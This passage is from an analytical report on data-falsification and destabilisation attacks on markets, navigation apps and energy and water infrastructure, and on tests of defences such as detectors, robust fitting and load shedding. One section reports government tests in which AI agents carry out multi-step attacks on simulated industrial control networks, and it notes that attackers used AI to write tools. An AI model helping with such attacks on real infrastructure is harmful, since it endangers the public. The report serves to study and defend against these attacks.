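In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that they plan to cancel before anyone accepts them, which gives a false picture of supply or demand. Spoofed orders feed false live data to any program that forecasts prices from the list of waiting orders. Sarao's software also moved his false orders whenever the market price moved, so the false data depended on the market's output.

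The government alleged that Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders at times that day. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

The conviction establishes that a manipulator was active in the market, but not that he caused the crash. By the government's own account, he switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many other days without a crash following. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) used detailed order records and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Its simulation produced a crash from the large sale and the day's market conditions alone.

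The authorities claimed only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance between buyers and sellers. This weaker claim is harder to rule out. As in the retraining example, a small contribution can be decisive when a system is already close to its stability limit. Showing that Sarao's contribution was decisive would require evidence that the market would have stayed stable without him.

Sarao wanted to profit from small price movements, and no court found that he intended a crash. Even if his fraud helped cause one, the crash would be an accidental result and not a destabilisation attack, which is deliberate by definition.

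### A false tweet moves the market

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 143 points, or nearly 1%, in roughly three minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about 136 billion dollars of market value on paper. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within a few more minutes. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors later charged alleged members.

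In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and US share prices briefly fell. Some trading programs scan news and social media for words that predict a fall in prices. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (Karppi and Crawford, 2016) uses the episode to discuss how such programs link online messages to markets. But people also read the tweet, and the size of the fall doesn't show how much of the selling came from software.

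The incident also does not show that automatic selling amplified the fall. Falling prices may have triggered further automatic sales, but prices would also have dropped and recovered if every trader had believed the tweet and then the denial. The market recovered quickly once the false information was gone, which suggests that it remained stable. Oil and government bonds moved at the same time, probably because their traders had seen the same news, so their movement is weak evidence that one market's failure spread to another.

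### Traffic jams that existed only on a map

The clearest demonstrations against a working predictive system come from navigation apps, which use the movements of their users' phones to estimate journey times and choose routes. In 2014, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben-Sinai, students at the Technion in Israel, made the app Waze display a false traffic jam by using software that imitated a large number of phones in slow-moving cars. They told the company what they had found. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang et al., 2016) independently showed that simulated devices could create false congestion on Waze and change the routes it recommended.

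For *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones along nearly empty streets in Berlin. His video shows the streets turning from green to red on Google Maps, as if traffic had come to a halt.

The readings from Weckert's 99 phones were accurate, since all the phones were moving at walking pace. The mistake was to infer that each phone represented a car. A check for false readings would not have caught this, but a check for 99 phones within a metre of one another might have.

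Weckert's video is also the main evidence for his result, and he published no record of the app's data that others could check. Google did not dispute the effect. It replied light-heartedly that its software could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but had not yet mastered carts.

The trick is probably easiest on a nearly empty street, because real traffic would make a false jam harder to maintain. Suppose the app simply averaged the speeds of all phones, and the 99 in the cart moved at 5 kilometres an hour. A single car at 50, carrying one phone, would raise the average only to about 5.5, but 300 such cars would raise it to about 39. The app's real calculation is not public and is surely more sophisticated.

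Neither demonstration measured whether real drivers changed route or whether other roads slowed down, so the effect of any feedback is unclear. Drivers who avoid the false jam take away the accurate readings that would expose it, so the error could sustain itself, though this would not make it grow. But the same drivers would slow the side streets, and the app would then send later drivers elsewhere, which could either spread the traffic out or make it swing between routes. The simulations of false road reports in Chicago can't show what the feedback would have done, because the simulated drivers ignored congestion.

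### Sabotage of Polish energy plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) and judged that their only purpose was destruction.

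CERT Polska reported that the wind and solar farms lost communication with the companies that run the local distribution networks. But the attackers failed to disrupt energy generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

Losing contact with a power plant can still affect a forecast, because the operator has to estimate output that it would normally measure. Suppose 30 farms are producing a total of 600 megawatts and the operator can estimate this to within 15%. The uncertainty is then 90 megawatts, which the 1,500-megawatt reserve of the hypothetical grid in the first section would easily cover. It would matter more on a grid with little reserve, or if the farms stopped generating at the same time. None of the published findings describes an attempt to exploit this uncertainty or to make the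 grid oscillate.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group. They agree there was an attacker, but their dispute shows that attribution can be uncertain even when investigators have the damaged equipment.

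The first public account was also incomplete. In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that attackers had struck a second heat and power plant that December, and that the investigation had taken more than three months. If a recent case appears to lack an element, investigators may therefore not have disclosed it yet.

### Refrigerators that heated up

The attack on French refrigeration caused much more physical damage. On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, so that the equipment warmed the food instead of cooling it. The heat started at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

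*French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, published in The Business Times, reports that Jeremy Beziaud, who manages a supermarket in Normandy, arrived to find freezers heating at 40°C. He said his equipment was working again later that day, but he had to throw away food worth 3,000 euros.

Estimates of the national cost are much less certain. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) puts the food losses at several tens of millions of euros. Even 20 million euros would average more than 28,000 per site, nine times Beziaud's loss. The Straits Times attributes a similar figure for the total cost to a single supermarket owner.

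On 9 November, the French government attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its investigators cited the computer infrastructure behind the attack, links to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). The attackers had also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". No court has tested the attribution, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached it. Iran routinely denies carrying out such operations.

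#### Many failures without a cascade

The attackers changed settings at each of the seven hundred sites, which failed in the same night because they used similar equipment with similar weaknesses. Engineers call this a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because no shop's freezer caused another's to fail. A common-cause failure can do as much harm as a cascade, but it stops when the attacker stops, and the number of victims can't exceed the number of devices the attacker reaches.

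In the reported October attack, refrigeration controllers followed false instructions and switched the equipment to heating, which raised the temperature. Although a refrigeration controller contains a feedback loop, the attack did not require a forecast or a growing oscillation.

The attack resembled a load-altering attack in that it changed the electricity use of hundreds of sites at once, but its effect on the grid was probably negligible. If each site's demand had risen by 50 kilowatts, the total increase would have been 35 megawatts, or less than 0.1% of a grid demand of 40,000 megawatts. Huang and colleagues' simulated grid absorbed a 1% jump in demand without triggering any protection.

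The French government uses "destabilisation" in a political sense. Its report, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026), uses the word for earlier operations against the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a video-display company, neither of which operated infrastructure that could become unstable in the engineering sense. A count of "destabilisation attacks" taken from official statements would therefore mix attempts to unsettle the public with attacks on a machine's dynamics.

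A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and affected refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores. Public accounts again describe attackers reaching more equipment rather than failures spreading from one site to another.

### The Iberian blackout as a comparison

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascading failure with no known attacker. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the sequence of events in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

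In the half-hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped the swings with steps such as reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but these also raised the voltage. Power plants then began to disconnect, some because the voltage was too high. While connected, the plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss let it rise further and put more plants at risk of disconnecting. Spain lost more than 2,000 megawatts of generation within about half a minute, after which the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid and its frequency collapsed.

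This was the kind of reinforcing loop an attacker would need. If losing 100 megawatts raises the voltage enough to disconnect another 80, and each further loss triggers another in the same proportion, the losses eventually stop at 500 megawatts in total. If the first loss disconnects another 120 instead, the losses keep growing until something breaks the loop. Automatic load shedding did not break it in this incident, and cutting off customers can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

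The day before, the Spanish grid operator used forecasts of demand and renewable output to decide which conventional plants had to run to control the voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found that the operator had scheduled ten plants, the fewest of any day that year, and did not replace one that became unavailable that evening. The operator replied that plants had failed to provide the required voltage control, while the generating companies blamed its planning. The dispute is about how much voltage control to schedule, and none of the findings suggests a feedback loop between a forecast and its own results.

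Neither inquiry found evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. A real grid can therefore amplify and spread a disturbance by itself, so the size or speed of a collapse is not evidence of an attacker. The case shows that the conditions for instability can exist on a large modern grid, but not that an outsider could recognise them in time or create them on purpose.

### How hard access is now

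Some of these attackers appear to have needed little skill to get in. Security experts told Reuters that the French operation seemed easy to carry out. In MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure said that the July 2026 attacks on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota did not appear to have required sophisticated techniques.

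The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 100 exposed water-system controllers that attackers targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* (2026). Some utilities issued boil-water notices, and some had to run their plants by hand for sustained periods. Minnesota officials said the state's drinking water remained safe. As in France, operators lost control of individual sites, but there was no sign that failures spread between them.

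In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described a continuing threat to industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps and motors, in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Feds Warn of Active Cyber Threat Targeting Siemens Devices*, the agencies said that attackers were using AI to write their tools, which reduces the skill and time needed. The agencies listed cascading effects among the possible consequences, but judged that the activity they had seen was probably reconnaissance to prepare for later disruption. The French case suggests why reconnaissance deserves attention. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the unit France blames for the refrigeration attack had surveyed industrial systems on a large scale, including some in France, six months earlier.

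#### Tests of AI models

Laboratory tests give some idea of how much of an attack AI can carry out alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lets models attack simulated networks, and in one exercise the target is an industrial control system. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that the newest models then available completed, on average, fewer than two of that exercise's seven steps.

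By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reportedly become the first model to complete the whole exercise, succeeding in about three of ten attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions reported this figure second-hand in *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* and had not confirmed it against the institute's own publication.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 30% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who could try three times would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The institute has cautioned that its simulated networks lack the active defenders that an attacker would often face. The results are good evidence that models are improving quickly at this kind of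 task, but they do not measure the chance of success against a working utility.

#### From access to instability

A single change of settings was enough to spoil food in France. By contrast, the feedback attacks described in the control-theory section require continuous, well-timed access, and a simulation by Jafari and colleagues suggests that tampering with a grid without knowledge of it would almost never destabilise it.

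*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, reports that attackers disrupted controllers in several sectors, partly by manipulating the data on operators' displays. This is the closest that official evidence comes to the false readings in the grid simulations. But the simulated attacks depended on false values that agreed with one another and led the operator to a harmful decision. An attacker can disrupt a plant with much cruder changes, such as making its displays useless, and operators who notice can switch to manual control, as some of the water utilities did.

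## Tests of defences that protect the forecast

If an operator recognises false data before using them, the attack does little harm. Researchers have proposed four ways to protect a forecast from tampering: comparing inputs with independent sources, fitting models that discount outliers, training models on altered examples, and screening inputs with a detector. Most tests use attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind, so it is hard to tell how well any of these methods would work against a determined adversary.

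*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports using such attacks to bypass ten detection methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

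Most of these defences protected image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts. A defence may survive a standard attack only because nobody has adapted the attack to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls success against attacks that do not adapt "necessary but not sufficient".

### Comparing inputs with independent sources

The two-thermometer forecast from the laboratory section, 30 + 0.5a − 0.4b, shows how a cross-check limits an attacker. Raising the first reading by a degree and lowering the second by a degree added 0.9 gigawatts. But the thermometers are only a few streets apart, so a gap of two degrees is suspicious. If the operator rejects any pair of readings that differ by more than half a degree, an attacker who knows this rule can move each reading by only a quarter of a degree. This adds 0.225 gigawatts, three-quarters less than before.

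A stricter limit would reduce the damage further but reject more genuine readings. The sources also have to be independent. Two weather apps that take their data from the same service will show the same false temperature, just as two falsified meters on one power line gave matching false readings of the flow.

Weather data are an obvious input to check because, as Chao and colleagues point out, they come from public sources. Chen and Tan recommend looking for inputs that don't fit the usual distribution of the data. Both papers measure the damage that false weather data can do, but neither tests how well a check would prevent it. Chen and Tan's results suggest that prevention would be difficult, since changes of 1°F moved some forecasts by more than 500 megawatts. Untampered data from two weather services can easily differ by 1°F, so a check strict enough to catch the attack would often reject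 good data.

### Fitting models that discount outliers

Suppose five meters measure the same quantity and read 100, 101, 99, 100 and 200. The mean is 120, far from four of the readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 100.

| Corrupted readings | All five readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100, 101, 99, 100, 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Two | 100, 101, 99, 200, 200 | 140 | 101 |
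| Three | 100, 101, 200, 200, 200 | 160.2 | 200 |

The median fails once the attacker controls most of the readings, because the genuine ones then look like the errors. A method's breakdown point is the largest fraction of bad data it can withstand. It is about half for the median and zero for the mean, since a single bad reading can move the mean any distance.

Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, apply the same principle to a demand forecast with 285 variables, including temperature, hour and month. Some earlier methods fit a model, discard the records furthest from it and refit. If false records distort the first fit badly enough, these methods discard genuine records. Song and Wang's method keeps every record but moves suspicious ones towards the fitted value, with the most distant ending up closest. With a threshold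 of 2, for example, it leaves records within 2 units of the fit unchanged, but treats a record 2.5 units away as if it were 1.6 away and one 10 units away as if it were 0.4 away.

In one test of a defence, researchers trained a forecasting model on hourly demand in New England from 2013 and 2014, with up to 80% of the values raised or lowered by random percentages, and tested it on demand from 2015. They report that the method made forecasts substantially more robust. On clean data, its average error was about 4.1%, almost the same as for ordinary regression.

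The simulated attacker did not know about the defence or adapt to it. Its random changes scattered the false records, so the unaltered ones may still have been the largest consistent group even when they were a minority. If an attacker instead lowered 60% of the records by the same 10%, the false records would be consistent with one another, and the method would probably treat the unaltered 40% as outliers. In Song and Wang's other simulations, all the methods they compared became less robust as the number of variables grew. Their paper is an unfinished draft with placeholder text instead of a conclusion.

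Robust fitting protects against data poisoning but not against false live readings, which enter after training. It may also discount unusual but accurate records, such as the few very hot days in a mild climate, and so make the model worse at forecasting the next hot day.

### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training is a defence against false live readings. In Anand and Pappas's version, the operator trains the model on clean data and searches for changes to the inputs that mislead it. The operator retrains the model on these altered inputs, paired with the correct outcomes, and repeats the process. In the thermometer example, the model would see many cases in which the two readings disagreed but demand stayed the same. Retraining would therefore push its weights from 0.5 and −0.4 towards 0.05 each, and the attack would lose its effect.

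Real models can fail in more ways. Attacks that set off no alarm could still raise the average error of Anand and Pappas's retrained model nearly fivefold, as described in the laboratory section.

Adversarial training, which exposes software to altered measurements, may also increase wear on equipment. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained software to keep a grid's voltage within limits by switching equipment. The software does not make forecasts, so the study is only indirect evidence. The version trained only on clean data learned more slowly than those trained on altered measurements and earned the lowest reward. A version trained on one kind of attack also kept voltage violations down when it faced another kind, but it switched equipment about 40% more often. The unfamiliar attack was a simpler, one-step relative of the one used in training, so the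 result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a newly designed attack.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, list the general drawbacks of adversarial training. It needs examples of attacks, takes a lot of computing and often makes a model less accurate on clean data. It is also impossible for operators who rent a commercial forecasting model that they cannot retrain.

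### Detecting tampered inputs

A detector is meant to stop false data from reaching the forecasting model, without changing the model itself. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2019) show how much a detector's success can depend on the attacker. They simulated a local network of 109 homes and businesses, in which one model forecast the next hour's demand from meter readings and temperature. A second model learned what normal readings looked like and flagged suspicious meters.

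When the researchers added random noise of about 20% to the readings of 30% of the meters, the detector was 98.1% accurate and missed only 2% of the altered meters. They then gave an attacker full knowledge of the forecaster and the detector, with the same limits on how many meters it could change and by how much, and the detector missed 98% of the altered meters.

| Data | Forecast error without the detector | Forecast error with the detector |
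|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Attack that seeks the largest error | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Attack that pushes the forecast down | 0.479 | 0.491 |

(The error is the mean squared error.)

The detector did little harm on clean data but prevented almost none of the damage, and in one case it made the forecast slightly worse. The comparison with noise overstates how much the attacker gained from knowing the detector, because the attacker also chose the direction of each change to mislead the forecast.

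Some researchers consider such a well-informed attacker unrealistic. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that an attacker may know the main model but is less likely to know which of many possible detectors protects it, and that a copy of the detector may not behave like the original. An attack then takes more work even if the detector is imperfect. This is a reasonable argument for using a detector, but it is weaker if the operator buys a standard product or follows a published design.

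#### Forecasts from parts of the record

Ma and colleagues designed a detector for time-series language models, large forecasting models that accept records of different lengths. The detector splits a record into parts, for example the odd and even hours, and makes a forecast from each. If nobody has tampered with the data, the forecasts should be similar. An attacker normally designs false readings for the whole record, so splitting it tends to disrupt their effect. If the forecasts differ too much, the detector rejects the input.

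Ma and colleagues tested the detector on records of transformer temperature in China and of electricity use in Illinois and Romania, with three forecasting models. In the main tests, the attacker could only query the model. The detector wrongly rejected between 0 and 7.2% of clean records and missed between 0 and 8.7% of attacks. Some of these rates are imprecise, because one test had only 66 clean records, so a single mistake changed its rate by 1.5 percentage points. When the attacker had full access to one of the models, the detector missed at most 1% of attacks.

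The operator can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. In one test on the transformer data, the results were:

| False alarms the operator planned for | Actual false alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The detector doesn't change the forecasting model, so clean records that it accepts produce the same forecasts as before. But it wrongly rejects some records and requires several extra forecasts for each input, which gets expensive if a supplier charges for every query.

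In the test that Ma and colleagues describe as adaptive, the attack was an existing method that nobody had adjusted to make the separate forecasts agree. It changed only 40% of the readings, and the detector missed 1% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% when the attack changed all the readings. They argue that the operator can choose at random how to split and compare records, so the attacker can't predict the check. But one of their examples has only 63 possible comparisons, so a computer could consider them all.

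A more basic limitation is that the detector only checks whether the forecasts agree with each other, so it can miss an error shared by all the readings. If every reading is 10% too low, the forecasts from odd and even hours will both be too low and will still agree.

#### Detection followed by repair

Rejecting an input leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a repair step in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. Five of them had also worked on Ma and colleagues' detector. Six small programs check for different signs of tampering. Some use a test in which the forecasting model predicts the latest part of the record from the earlier part, and the prediction is compared with the readings. A seventh combines their findings and decides whether to accept the input. If it rejects the input, the system smooths out rapid fluctuations, using a similar clean record from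 the same customer as a guide. If no past record is similar enough, the system assumes that recent demand will continue.

The researchers used demand data from the United States and Romania and from individual customers, and tried two existing attack methods. They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Their versions scored between 0.78 and 1.00, while the detector built into a commercial forecasting model never exceeded 0.32. In a separate comparison, the best version caught 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean inputs. Detection and repair took less than 15 milliseconds.

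These figures are impressive, but the detector learned from examples of the same two attacks that it later faced, and the attacks were large, both of which made the test easier. Shi and colleagues measure the error in an input against the record's natural variation, so a score of 1 is as bad as replacing the record with a flat line at its average. The score was above 2 in every test before repair and still above 1.5 afterwards, although these scores are averages, which records with nearly constant demand can inflate. Forecast errors fell by 39 to 89% for one model and 9 to 45% for another.

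In the threat model, the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. The tested attacks didn't use that knowledge, so the results don't show whether the system would withstand such an attacker.

The third part of the system is a language model that searches equipment logs for signs of an attack and reports to a human auditor. On a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days. It caught all seven cases of malicious commands but only two of the four attacks that falsified measurements to mislead the control room.

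### False alarms and heat waves

At a false alarm rate of 2.2%, a system that checks one input an hour would raise nearly 200 false alarms a year. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, there will be about 230 false alarms for every attack the system catches. About half of the inputs in tests of these defences are attacks, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in service.

A false alarm can also cause the shortage that the defence is meant to prevent. Suppose a heat wave raises demand on the hypothetical grid in the first section from 30,000 to 32,000 megawatts. A detector rejects the unusual readings, and the operator falls back on the previous day's figure. The reserve covers only 1,500 of the extra 2,000 megawatts, so the operator has to cut off 500 megawatts of demand.

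Heat waves are a likely cause of such mistakes because a detector learns what is normal from past records. Air conditioners push demand outside the usual range, and a forecast from the cooler days before fails to match it. A false record can produce the same signs. Shi and colleagues' repair method also performed worst on rare events:

| Conditions | Input error removed | Rejected inputs repaired | Repairs that worsened the forecast |
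|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer and season | 62% | 94% | 2.1% |
| Change of season | 43% | 73% | 8.4% |
| Rare event | 29% | 55% | 9.7% |

Independent sources are the best way to tell a real heat wave from falsified data. A real one also appears on other thermometers and in neighbouring regions, so an attacker would have to falsify those records too.

In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief for the research centre CSET, Cary and Cebul (2020) warn that attackers could deliberately trigger false alarms until operators stop taking alerts seriously. Making a detector more sensitive would help such an attacker.

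### Protecting stored process data

Industrial sites keep past measurements in a database called a data historian. Cary and Cebul recommend protecting it because an attacker could train a model of the site on its contents and then use the model to produce believable false readings. They expect this to help advanced attackers more than unskilled ones. They do not test this argument in their brief, but the simulated attack on a supercomputer's cooling system supports it, since that malware learned which accidents to imitate from nine months of stored cooling records.

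Secrecy can protect only part of this information. The New England and Illinois demand records in the tests above are public, so an attacker can learn a whole region's demand patterns from them. The historian is more valuable for unpublished details, such as the normal readings of individual meters, which could also help an attacker work out what a detector will accept.

Operators need to protect these records from alteration as well as theft. Ma and colleagues set their detector's threshold from clean records, and Shi and colleagues use such records to guide repairs, so an attacker who could change them might cause either defence to treat false data as normal. Continually updating the threshold adds to this risk, because any attack that gets through becomes part of the standard for judging the next input. However, in one of Ma and colleagues' tests, updating the threshold with each accepted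 input cut the share of missed attacks from 6.8% to 3.9%.

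## Tests of defences that contain the damage

Detectors miss some attacks, so an operator also needs ways to limit the harm once a forecast is wrong or an attacker is inside the system. The operator can cut off selected customers, slow devices down, hold spare capacity, split the grid, switch to manual control or halt a market. Most of these measures work even if the attacker has not been identified.

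### Cutting the right load during an attack

Ordinary load shedding cuts off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. An attack that adds a feedback loop can make oscillations grow even when supply and demand balance on average. Load shedding then helps only if it changes the grid so that the oscillations shrink.

Tackett and colleagues used two simulated attacks on their 14-point test grid to demonstrate the problem. Both attacks alter the same quantity at the same place, but the first responds to a reading from another connection point and the second to a reading from a generator. The simulated operator cuts off the same load in both cases, which stops the first attack but makes the second worse.

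A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a disturbance returns 1.1 times as large after each trip round either loop. Cutting the load changes how strongly the altered quantity affects other parts of the grid. If the effect on the connection point becomes a fifth weaker, the disturbance returns 0.88 times as large and dies out. If the effect on the generator becomes a fifth stronger, it returns 1.32 times as large.

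#### Spotting a growing oscillation

To detect an attack, Tackett and colleagues use modified Prony analysis, a method that grid engineers already apply to slow swings between distant regions. It takes the latest stretch of a signal, such as the frequency, and fits it with a sum of waves of the form

A·e^(σt)·cos(ωt + φ)

where A is the wave's initial size, ω its rate, φ its timing and σ its growth rate. The wave dies out if σ is negative and grows if σ is positive. The software repeats the fit as new readings arrive, discards waves that look like noise, and raises an alarm if any remaining wave is growing.

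Suppose an operator measures the frequency four times per swing and finds deviations of 10, 0, −11, 0 and 12.1 thousandths of a hertz. Each reading is −1.1 times the reading two places earlier, so the oscillation grows by 21% with each full swing. An alarm set to sound at a deviation of half a hertz would sound about 20 swings later.

Tackett and colleagues report that the method detected the attacks they tried, but give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. A false alarm seems possible when something outside the grid forces it to swing, as the synchronised data-centre jobs did, because such a swing also grows at first before it levels off.

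#### How well the classifier chose

After the alarm, a classifier takes ten seconds of measurements from the whole grid and predicts whether cutting a particular load would restore stability. Repeating this for every load gives the operator a list of cuts that should work. The researchers used 12,808 simulated cases, each pairing one attack with one cut, and the reported results cover 2,561 of them. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

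| Result of the cut in the simulation | Cases | Prediction: safe | Prediction: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid becomes stable | 599 | 407 | 192 |
| Grid does not become stable | 1,962 | 21 | 1,941 |

The classifier's precision for safe cuts was 0.95, meaning 95% of the cuts it recommended worked. Its recall was 0.68, meaning it found 68% of the cuts that would have worked. The paper's headline result is an overall F1 score of 0.92, but its detailed results list 0.92 as the accuracy and give average F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.87, depending on the averaging method. An accuracy of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every cut would score 0.77.

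The researchers made the classifier cautious because a wrong recommendation could strengthen the attack. As a result, it overlooks some useful cuts. On average, at least one or two cuts worked against an attack, but for many attacks no single cut worked. When only one cut works, the classifier misses it about a third of the time. No load was the right one to cut against every attack, so an operator could not rely on one cut prepared in advance.

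All the data came from a simulator made by the researchers' own company, Achilles Heel Technologies, which also passed on the US Department of Energy's funding for the work. Part of the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test. Technical faults limited the data to about half of the possible combinations of attack and cut, and the missing combinations may have been harder or easier than the rest.

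Simple rules label each run as stable or unstable, based mainly on the last quarter of the signal, and Tackett and colleagues expect these rules to fail on noisy data. They also split the samples between training and testing, where each sample is one attack with one cut. The test samples may therefore include attacks that were used in training with a different cut, which are easier to classify than new attacks.

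A working version would need rapid measurements from the entire grid. Control rooms usually collect data too slowly for this, and distance adds delay. Local controllers could react faster, but if many of them shed load independently, together they could destabilise the grid. The researchers didn't test what happens if an attacker falsifies readings from a sensor that the classifier relies on.

### Random delays

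A simpler measure is to delay each device by a random time so that they don't all act together. If 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts start at the same moment, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. With random delays of up to 600 seconds, about 167 chargers start in a typical second.

| How the chargers start | Rise in demand | Total after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 700 MW immediately | 700 MW |
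| Random delay of up to 600 seconds | about 1.2 MW a second | 700 MW |
| Random delay of up to 1,800 seconds | about 0.4 MW a second | about 233 MW |

The delay spreads the rise over time but does not make it smaller. If the grid's generators can raise their output by 1 megawatt a second, they fall 100 megawatts behind by the end of a 600-second delay. If the delay is 1,800 seconds, they keep up easily.

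Britain requires such delays under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*. A charge point must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds (ten minutes) before it starts charging or changes its rate of charging. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements* describes the purpose as protecting the grid when many chargers operate at once. The rules are a precaution against chargers switching at the same time by accident as much as against attacks.

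How much these delays help against an attacker depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker sends a false price or discount message, chargers that apply the delay would still respond gradually. An attacker who controls the chargers' software might be able to remove the delay. The regulations also require the maximum delay to be remotely adjustable, so the protection depends on the security of the channel that carries those adjustments.

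Random delays would also disrupt an attack that switches devices in time with swings in the grid's frequency. These swings last seconds, so the effects of chargers that respond minutes apart would average out. But the regulations exempt chargers while they are providing fast balancing services to the grid, because those services would be useless after a ten-minute wait. The exemption covers devices that can respond quickly to the grid's needs, an ability that a fast feedback attack would also require.

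### Rate limits and reserve

A rate limit restricts how much a device or controller can change its output in a given time. It can contain a controller that overreacts, like the one in the first section that turned a surplus of 10 megawatts into a shortage of 12. Without a limit, that controller's error grows to about 62 megawatts after ten steps. If it can change supply by no more than 15 megawatts a step, the surplus of 10 becomes a shortage of 5, then a surplus of 6, and then alternates indefinitely between a shortage of 7.2 and a surplus of 7.8.

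The limit has kept the swings small but has not made the system stable. It also slows the response to a real emergency. After the sudden loss of a 300-megawatt power station, the same controller would need at least 20 steps to replace the missing supply.

The Iberian blackout shows why engineers might accept a slower response. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that some generators had no limit on how fast they could change their output. Fast changes in output caused fast changes in voltage, and sometimes affected the grid as abruptly as switching equipment on or off.

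Reserve capacity covers an unexpected rise in demand, whatever its cause, but an operator has to pay for it before knowing whether an attack will happen. *Mitigating Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids Using Cyber-Resilient Economic Dispatch* (2022) argues that protecting a grid in advance is expensive, partly because the operator doesn't know the attacker's capabilities and has to prepare for the worst case.

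Suppose the hypothetical grid with 1,500 megawatts of reserve adds another 1,500. At an assumed 5 dollars per megawatt per hour, the extra reserve costs about 66 million dollars a year. If its only use were to prevent an attack that does a billion dollars of damage, it would be worth buying only if the chance of that attack were above 6.6% a year. As the batteries study showed, nobody has a reliable figure for that chance. However, extra reserve also covers breakdowns and ordinary forecast errors.

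The 2022 paper proposes changing the generators' schedule only after the operator has detected an attack. On the same assumptions, holding the extra reserve for 100 hours a year would cost 750,000 dollars. The saving depends on detecting the attack early, because a large power station can take hours to start.

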